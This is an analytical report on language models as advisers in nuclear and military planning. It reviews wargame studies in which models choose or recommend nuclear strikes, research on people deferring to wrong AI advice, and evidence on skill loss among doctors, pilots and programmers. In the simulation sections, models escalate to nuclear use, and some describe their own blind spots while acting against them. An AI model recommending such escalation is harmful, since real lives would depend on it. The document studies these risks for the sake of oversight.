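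Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, is most interested in using models to predict how an adversary would respond. Peters gives an example, with invented numbers, in which the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A model supplied with profiles of Chinese leaders, China's aims and both sides' forces might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. A commander could also ask the model which of several nuclear strikes would be most likely to end the war. People would make the decision, with the forecast as one input among several.

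STRATCOM has publicly described using AI for logistics, but not for predicting how an adversary would respond. Planners already have to guess how China would respond, though, and a model could work through far more possibilities than a planning staff. Peters argues that if models can predict an adversary's response better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. The experiments so far have mostly tested what models choose when they play the part of a government or advise one, not how well they predict an adversary's response.

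### The first simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had each of five language models run all eight countries in an imaginary world. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each model in each of three starting situations: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. They didn't tell the models it was a simulation.

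GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the peaceful scenario, about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, or 1.2 per game. The most extreme model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and it once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

Rivera and colleagues scored each action for escalation, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Every model had a positive average score after the first turn, but a positive score didn't require much escalation. A country that took one peaceful step and one act of "posturing", worth 4 points, scored +2. The sudden jumps are more worrying, because in some games the score rose by more than half in a single turn and the researchers found no reliable pattern that would have predicted it.

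For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president during an imagined confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams facing the same choices, and compared the responses. None of the game's 21 possible actions was nuclear.

The models chose about half the actions roughly as often as the experts did, but they could be more aggressive on the others. They were also poor at imitating people. Their simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and the results did not differ significantly whether the researchers described all of them as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths". When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels.

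### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear superpowers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. By Payne's count, at least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the 21 games.

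Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation replaced its action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline games also had more desperate storylines, such as an expected nuclear attack, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

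The rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A threat to destroy cities had limited effect until one side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, Payne's instructions said that success "requires decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2, the most restrained model in the open-ended games, lost every one it played against another model. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, but the rules offered little reward for conceding.

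The 95% figure may also be too high. Payne ranked the options on a scale that the models couldn't see and counted anything at 450 or above as nuclear use. A threat to destroy cities scored 850, so a model that made this threat without launching a weapon would apparently have counted as using nuclear weapons.

### Models as advisers

In two studies from August 2026, models gave a recommendation instead of playing a leader through a long game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised the only nuclear-armed country in the last round of a two-country board game. Launching a nuclear strike always won the game, and the opponent could not retaliate.

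GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 recommended a launch in at least 83% of runs in every version of the game, even when their side was already winning. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch in 90% of runs when its side would otherwise lose, but never when its side was level or ahead. Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. The instructions never mentioned civilians, so a model could reasonably have treated the launch as a winning move in a game.

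In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, ran a much larger test with more realistic questions. They collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios. Half of the scenarios were crises with five choices: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers to these crises, but they recommended nuclear threats far more often. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

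Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons in a crisis, but it rejected cooperation on arms control more often than five of the other seven models did.

### Why do the results differ so much?

| Study | Role of the model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Leaders of eight countries | Nuclear actions as a share of all actions | 0–0.2%, or about 7% for the model without safety training |
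| Payne | Leaders of two superpowers | Games with nuclear use | 95% |
| Touchent | Adviser in a board game | Recommendations to launch | 0–100%, depending on the model, the situation and the language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser in a single crisis | Recommendations to use nuclear weapons | Under 2% |

Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because each game involves many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and two players chose an action each turn, for a total of about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. A model that seems safe on single questions may therefore be much less safe over a long crisis.

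The model's role also matters. Playing a leader who wants to win is a different task from setting out the risks of each option for someone else, so Payne's result is weak evidence of what GPT-5.2 would tell a planning staff.

A game's rules can largely determine the result. *Age of LLM* (2026), a test based on a strategy game, recorded a nuclear rate of 78% and first interpreted it as a failure of deterrence. The paper withdrew that interpretation after concluding that the rate was largely due to the game's rules, under which launches took place in secret.

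A high rate of escalation is hard to interpret without human players for comparison. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, 94% of the human teams that acted aggressively in the first half did so again in the second. Of the human teams that began by de-escalating, 65% later turned aggressive, compared with 73% to 86% for the models. Rivera and colleagues cite other wargames in which people were more cautious than the models in their own study. But no experts have answered the questions that Jensen and colleagues used, and Payne's games had no human players. People may also take more risks in a game than in a real crisis because they know that nobody will die.

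### Can anyone check a forecast of nuclear war?

Peters's imaginary forecast gives a 12% chance of some kind of nuclear response. Suppose a second model puts the chance at 24%. If the United States attacked the base and China didn't use nuclear weapons, that outcome would barely help us choose between the models, because it is only about 1.2 times as likely under the first as under the second. It would take about 20 similar crises, all ending without nuclear use, to favour the first model by 20 to one.

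Planners could test models on events that happen more often than nuclear crises, such as responses to sanctions, military exercises and border clashes, as long as the events happened after the model was trained. If events that a model gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time, planners would have some reason to trust its forecasts of similar events. To trust its forecasts of a nuclear crisis, they would also have to assume that a government behaves in much the same way when it fears a nuclear attack.

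Human strategists have no record of predicting nuclear wars either. Probasco and colleagues point out that few military models of battles and campaigns have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics, and that commanders use them anyway. A fair test would compare a language model with the experts it would assist, on questions that both could get wrong. Even an excellent model would leave some uncertainty, because Chinese leaders may not know themselves what they would do in a crisis.

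*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

### Accuracy, stability and candour

A good adviser gets the facts right, gives the same advice when someone rewords the question, and admits what they don't know. A language model can do one of these things without doing the others.

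Factual accuracy is the easiest to test, since anyone can look up a missile's range or the terms of a treaty, but none of these simulation studies tested it directly. Payne came closest, by measuring how well models predicted their opponents' next moves. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions were within 50 points of the actual move on the study's scale 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini 3 Flash's 51%. But a border raid scored 50 and all-out conventional war 100, so a model that predicted a raid when its opponent chose all-out war would have counted as correct. The opponents were language models too, and they may be easier to predict than a foreign government.

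There is much more evidence on stability, meaning whether a model gives the same answer each time, and most of it is unfavorable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the choices in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13%. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 30% of runs, a planner who asks once will probably not see that advice, but one who asks five times has an 83% chance of seeing it at least once.

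When sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike were added to the question, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

In Touchent's board game, the language made a larger difference. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. When its side was already winning, telling it to do all its analysis in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%. An officer could easily add such an instruction without expecting it to affect the advice.

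Engineers can make a model's answers more uniform by reducing the randomness with which it selects words, but this would hide the disagreement between answers without improving the advice. Asking the question many times and reporting how the answers split is more useful. Even then, agreement is not evidence of good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

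There is less evidence about the models' candour. Payne asked them to assess their own abilities, and some of the answers were perceptive, but two models described weaknesses without correcting for them. GPT-5.2 wrote that recognising its uncertainty had not improved its predictions, and it continued to underestimate its opponents. Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear attack in the same turn.

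An honest forecaster also gives probabilities that match how often the predicted events happen. A language model will give a figure such as 68% whenever asked, whether or not there are good grounds for it.

### What have better models improved?

Training models to follow instructions and avoid harm seems to make them much less likely to use nuclear weapons. In the 2024 simulations, the version of GPT-4 with this training never used them, while the version without it used them about 20 times per game. Reasoning has also improved. Payne's models kept track of their opponents' bluffs and formed a distinct and often accurate picture of each opponent, whereas the simulated advisers of 2024 mostly agreed with one another.

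Newer models also vary their answers more according to whom they are playing or advising. When Jensen and colleagues changed only the country in each scenario, the average share of nuclear recommendations ranged from 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea. In a sample they read closely, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. This is progress from models that treated pacifists and sociopaths alike, but it doesn't show that the newer models represent each country correctly. China's rate was only just below Britain's, and the lowest was for the United States, which has made no such promise.

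Instability remained a serious problem in the models tested in 2026. Differences between the studies make it hard to tell whether it has lessened, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. Models have improved most at producing coherent arguments, which does not show that they forecast reliably.

Planners can benefit from a coherent argument without trusting any percentages, for example by asking a model for responses they haven't considered and having specialists judge each one. Jensen and colleagues found a small example when they reran some questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. In 14 of 24 answers on arms control, the models chose it over the original options, which were to cooperate or not. All 14 answers proposed conditional cooperation, an option the experts who wrote the list had left out.

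## Do people defer to AI advice when it is wrong?

Specialists can safely use a language model's suggestions only if they are willing to reject the bad ones. In experiments with several kinds of software, people have followed wrong advice from about 8% to 80% of the time. They were least likely to follow it when they could check the answer themselves or soon learned that the advice was wrong.

### Errors of commission, omission and rejection

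Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where someone misses something the software did not flag. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing prompts the person to check.

People can also reject good advice, a fault psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output.

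### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn and colleagues also ran a rare experiment on automation bias in a military group. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. They had either seven or ten seconds to decide. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and the cadets could keep their answer or change it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had taken part in an earlier survey in nine countries.

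The researchers deliberately made half of the AI's recommendations wrong. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

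The difference may come from military training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't confirm this because the cadets volunteered and took the test three years after the civilians. The cadets were also students at a screen rather than officers in a crisis, and they could compare each aircraft with a guide. A planner who receives an estimate of enemy air defences has no such guide.

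Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The researchers counted anyone who received correct advice and didn't switch answers as having rejected it. They say they included only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but they count 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if they had included every easier round with AI advice. If they did include all those rounds, many of the "rejections" came from people whose first answer was already correct.

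In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a survey of 9,000 adults to study how experience with AI affects people's response to its advice. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. They think a little knowledge makes people overconfident, while more knowledge teaches them the technology's limits.

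The fall at the upper end depends on few people, since only 25 respondents answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly. Switching less often isn't always better, because half the advice was right. Neither experiment tested errors of omission, where people miss something because the software didn't alert them, since everyone received a recommendation before they could change their answer.

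### Without feedback, a bad adviser keeps its influence

A conversation with a language model gives people more to judge than a one-line recommendation does, but it doesn't necessarily help them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a model. The researchers told one version of the model to always argue for the right answer and another to always argue for the wrong one.

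When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so they had not learned which model to trust. Reliance began high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

An analyst who accepts a wrong label on a satellite image may never learn that it was wrong, whereas a mechanic finds out when a pump breaks.

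Wrong advice can also make people less willing to say they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), 3,132 people across five experiments answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that their language model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it.

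In a later experiment, when no money was at stake, access to AI raised participants' average confidence from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When participants won ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those with AI consulted it a little less and got 17% right. Such overconfidence matters in intelligence work, where the best answer is often that a picture is too unclear to judge.

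The participants' trust in the model may have been reasonable, since language models can answer many questions about films and nobody had told the participants that this one would fail on these. Marcoccia and colleagues designed the task so that trusting the model would be a mistake, so the results are good evidence of how people behave when an apparently competent system fails, but not of how often such systems fail.

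The highest rate of deference to wrong AI advice comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Participants accepted wrong AI answers about 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. Shaw and Nave call this habit "cognitive surrender".

### A simulated nuclear crisis

The European Leadership Network, a security policy group, ran a workshop in which former military advisers, behavioural scientists, technology developers and others worked through the same imagined nuclear crisis three times (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026, *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*). In the first round, they had ordinary intelligence and diplomatic options. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. In the third, software also warned them where bias might enter their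 decisions, without recommending what to do.

Participants said that groups took the AI's output as support when it agreed with their expectations and tended to set it aside when it disagreed. One person said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." Participants also worried that a low predicted chance of war could tempt leaders to take more risks.

The workshop can suggest how AI might mislead a group of advisers, but it can't show how often that would happen. The software was an early prototype, and the findings are participants' reflections, many of them about what real leaders might do. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain any improvement in the third round. A proper test of selective trust would give half the groups a forecast that supported their first view and the other half an equally accurate forecast that contradicted it, then compare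 how often each half accepted it.

If selective trust is common, human reviewers are least likely to catch errors that match their expectations. A team that expects an enemy to disperse its launchers will question a report that the launchers are still in their garages, but may accept a false report that they are on the road.

### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In March its software misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and on 2 April it misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

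Two of the 11 targets that US Patriot units fired at during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were on their own side. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory review, Hawley (2007) traces the shootings to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but operators' training did not cover this. Crews practised rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Patriot community's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

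Hawley calls the result automation bias but warns against blaming the crews too much, since they largely did what the Army had trained them to do. If operators trust a system too much because of their orders rather than out of habit, telling them to be more alert would not remove the cause.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, also found that operators had learned to trust the software, but it listed other failures first. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and weak communications left some batteries with little information from outside. The board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, so it is uncertain whether more sceptical crews would have saved either aircraft. The Register (2004) reported that Britain's defence ministry likewise pointed to inexperienced crews who relied heavily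 on technology but lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

Conditions in Iraq also made false alarms from the Patriot software likely. Its designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, but the crews there faced only nine enemy missiles, amid 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. A system that correctly identified 99.99% of those flights would still misidentify about four, nearly half the number of real missiles.

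### How many errors does a reviewer stop?

Suppose a system gets 2% of its outputs wrong and a person reviews each one. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 0.4% of the outputs are wrong and get through. If deference cuts the catch rate to 20%, 1.6% get through, four times as many. In both cases, the record would show that a human approved every output that went forward.

| Review of 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong | Errors that get through |
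|---|---|
| No review | 200 |
| Reviewer catches 80% of errors | 40 |
| Reviewer catches 20% of errors | 160 |
| Reviewer catches 80% of false alerts but never checks for missed targets | 120 |

The last row assumes that half of the 200 errors are false alerts and half are missed targets. The reviewer catches 80 of the 100 false alerts but none of the 100 missed targets. Measuring only how well analysts check alerts would therefore give a catch rate of 80%, when the rate for the whole process is 40%.

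A second reviewer helps less than one might expect if both reviewers defer to the AI. Two people who each independently catch 20% of errors would miss 128 out of 200, more than three times as many as one careful person would miss. If the second reviewer relaxes because the first has approved the output, even more errors will get through.

Making the system more accurate may not improve the final result if reviewers trust it more and catch fewer of its errors. If a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs and reviewers catch 80% of them, 40 get through. If a new version makes only 50 errors but the catch rate falls to 20%, 40 still get through.

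### What makes people defer more?

A long run of correct outputs can make people more likely to defer to a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of research which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a system errs once in 1,000 outputs and an analyst checks 20 a day, the analyst will meet an error about every ten working weeks. It is hard to keep checking every output carefully for that long without finding an error, and the checking may seem like a waste of time.

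Time and workload limit how much anyone can check. An analyst reviewing 50 outputs in an eight-hour shift has almost ten minutes for each, while one reviewing 2,000 has about 14 seconds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that tight deadlines can prevent thorough analysis. It also warns that a single program can combine several analyses that people once did separately, leaving the user only to approve or reject the result (ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*). Even a user who wants to check the work may have no way to do so.

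The experimental evidence on time pressure is less clear. People in Horowitz and Kahn's survey changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but in those rounds they both had less time and saw less of the aircraft. According to Marcoccia and colleagues' summary of Shaw and Nave's experiments, neither time pressure nor paying people for correct answers eliminated the tendency to follow a mistaken AI.

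People who are skilled at a task are somewhat less likely to defer to AI advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got them all wrong. The way a system is described also affects deference. West Point cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. Both advisers were wrong equally often in the cadets' experiment, though relying more on a tested system is sensible if the description is true.

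There is less evidence on how rank affects deference. Participants in the European Leadership Network's workshop said that groups often followed whoever spoke most confidently, and that they felt social pressure not to reopen an agreed interpretation. If a commander has already endorsed an AI forecast, a junior officer who questions it is also questioning the commander. An effect of rank is plausible, but the evidence comes from people's accounts of their experience, not from a measured comparison.

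*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested displays that presented an AI's advice in more or less detail, some with explanations in ordinary language. People followed 68% of the correct advice with one of the less detailed displays and 77% with a more detailed one, but the share of wrong advice they overruled fell from 44% to 35%. The more detailed display made people more likely to follow the advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

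### When is it right to defer?

The same experiment provides a strong argument for deference, because participants would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overruled it in about 31% of trials, and it had been right in two-thirds of those. Even if they found the correct answer every time they overruled a mistake, they were right only about 64% of the time.

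*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people check chatbots' answers, notes that under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance, and that some people hesitate to accept predictions even from models much more accurate than humans. If a system is right 95% of the time and its users can't tell which outputs are wrong, following it when it is wrong isn't evidence of bias.

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Crews who paused to question every alert might have saved the two aircraft but let a missile through.

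Suppose an analyst and an AI system each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows a launcher. The analyst is right 80% of the time, and the two make mistakes independently. The table shows which is more likely to be right when they disagree.

| Accuracy of the system | Accuracy of the analyst | Chance that the system is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 83% |
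| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 27% |

The analyst should usually defer to the system in the first row, but doing so in the last row would usually be a mistake. The system's average accuracy is a poor guide to when to defer, because the same system could belong in the first row for pictures of open desert and in the last for pictures of snow-covered forest. The analyst may also have information that the system lacks, and should then defer less readily.

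Review can also add errors. In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 80% of a system's mistakes removes 160 errors from 10,000 outputs. But if the same reviewer wrongly overrules 2% of the 9,800 correct outputs, that adds 196 errors, leaving more than there would be without review. Review reduces total errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrules less than about 1.6% of the correct outputs. For a system that is wrong 20% of the time, that limit rises to 20%.

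This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is seldom true in nuclear work. Accepting a false report of an attack could be far worse than spending two more minutes on a true one. If accepting one error did as much harm as wrongly overruling the system ten times, the break-even point in the first example would rise from 1.6% to about 16%. A planner may therefore have good reason to question a system even if it is usually more accurate than the staff.

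A planner deciding how far the staff should defer to the system would need to know how accurate it is on the kind of case at hand, and how accurate the staff are on the same cases without it. The planner would also need to know whether the staff and the system tend to make the same mistakes, how often reviewers catch errors, how often they overrule correct outputs, and how much harm each mistake would do. Counting how often the staff approve the system's outputs does not provide any of this information.

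Engineers can collect most of these figures for aircraft parts, and for satellite images when someone later confirms what was on the ground, but not for forecasts of nuclear retaliation. With those forecasts, a planner has no good grounds for deferring to the model or for assuming that the staff would do better without it.

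## Does working with AI weaken analysts' own skills?

Whether a planner should trust the staff over the software depends on how skilled the staff are without it, and their skills may change after the software has done their work for a few years. Experiments show that people often learn less when AI gives them the answers. The evidence that AI erodes skills people already have is weaker, and no public study appears to have tested for this erosion in nuclear planners.

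### From automation to a lost skill

The argument that AI weakens skills has five steps. For a team that counts missile launchers in satellite images, they are:

1. Software takes over the routine counting.
2. The analysts count by hand less often and get worse at it.
3. Recruits never learn, because the easy images that used to train them now go to the software.
4. As older analysts retire, fewer people can tell when the software is wrong.
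5. If the software fails, the team can't go back to counting by hand.

The first step has begun at NGA, where software already does part of the basic analytic work.

In a hypothetical team, 20 analysts split the review of 10,000 outputs a year, 200 of which are wrong. Analysts who have learned to count catch 80% of the errors in their share, and those who haven't catch 20%. Each year one trained analyst retires and an untrained recruit replaces them.

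| Years since the software arrived | Analysts who can count | Errors that get through each year | The same, if the software's errors halve every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 15 | 70 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 25 |
| 15 | 5 | 130 | 16 |
| 20 | 0 | 160 | 10 |

If the software stays the same, four times as many errors get through after 20 years. If it improves quickly, fewer errors get through even though the team has lost its skill, so a manager who looks only at the results will see nothing wrong.

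The table covers only recruits who never acquire the skill. Older analysts may also lose some of their skill, though they could probably relearn it faster than a beginner would learn it. An organisation can also lose a skill when the people who have it leave and their records are incomplete.

*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* credits the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge with an early account, in her paper "Ironies of Automation", of how machines designed to improve a human ability can end up weakening it. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to nuclear forces in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*. They warn that a leader's staff could struggle to gather and analyse information after years of relying on AI, and that a staff that had stopped thinking creatively might fail to find an alternative to using nuclear weapons. They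 base these warnings on earlier research and expert workshops, and did not measure anyone's skills.

Some skills are safe to lose. Few people would want planners to calculate blast damage with slide rules again. The most important skills are the ones people need to notice a wrong answer or to work without the software.

### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI weakens experienced people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen, much as a launcher detector marks vehicles. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

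After the centres introduced AI, they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not rule out other differences.

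Chance may also have contributed. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors' rate from 25.2% to 22.4%. A group that does unusually well in one period will often do less well in the next, whatever happens in between. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

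Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose skills built over a career. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when AI was off. That would still harm patients, but doctors could regain their focus faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

A later trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how many found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

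| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate appeared higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence on whether those doctors learned from AI.

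The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one, because both are compatible with a modest loss of skill. The Norwegian margin of error for experienced doctors included a fall from 28% to about 23%, and the Polish margin included a fall of less than two percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A commentary on another colonoscopy study takes the opposite view in its title, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

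### Pilots without their computers

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average.

The 16 pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the main aids off. They had more trouble with the thinking that the computers normally did for them. When they flew without the flight management computer, only one completed the route with no significant navigation error. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing.

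The researchers also gave the pilots a faulty altimeter and secretly disabled the system that would have warned them. All 16 noticed that something was wrong, but they had more trouble working out which instrument to believe. Five did not check another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

These results are worrying because an analyst's job is more like navigating than handling the controls. But Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the same pilots navigated earlier in their careers, and no comparison group that flew without automation. None of the 16 pilots had recently practised the older method of navigation. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors, which suggests that people may keep a skill better if they follow what the computer is doing. It could equally mean that attentive pilots are better at both following the computer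 and navigating.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) found more damage to hand-flying skills. In a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, long-haul crews flew a manual landing approach less accurately than short-haul crews. Long-haul pilots fly only a few times a month and also use automation heavily, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Recent practice predicted a pilot's accuracy better than total flying experience did.

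The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how hard it can be to tell a lost skill from one a person never had. The autopilot disconnected after a speed sensor gave faulty readings, leaving the crew to fly by hand, and the aircraft stalled over the Atlantic. The accident report listed among the causes that the crew had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, although writers often cite the crash as a case of skill loss.

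### Learning with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because several researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers completed two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

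The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the researchers worked. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when checking an AI's work. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the code averaged 86%. Those who handed over the whole task averaged 39%, and those who relied on the assistant to fix their errors averaged 24%. These groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have been more curious.

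*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people solved fraction problems with or without a chatbot, then three more without help. Those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for the others. An earlier version of the experiment found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but the researchers admit that that version may have kept more weak participants in the AI group. In the later version, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%.

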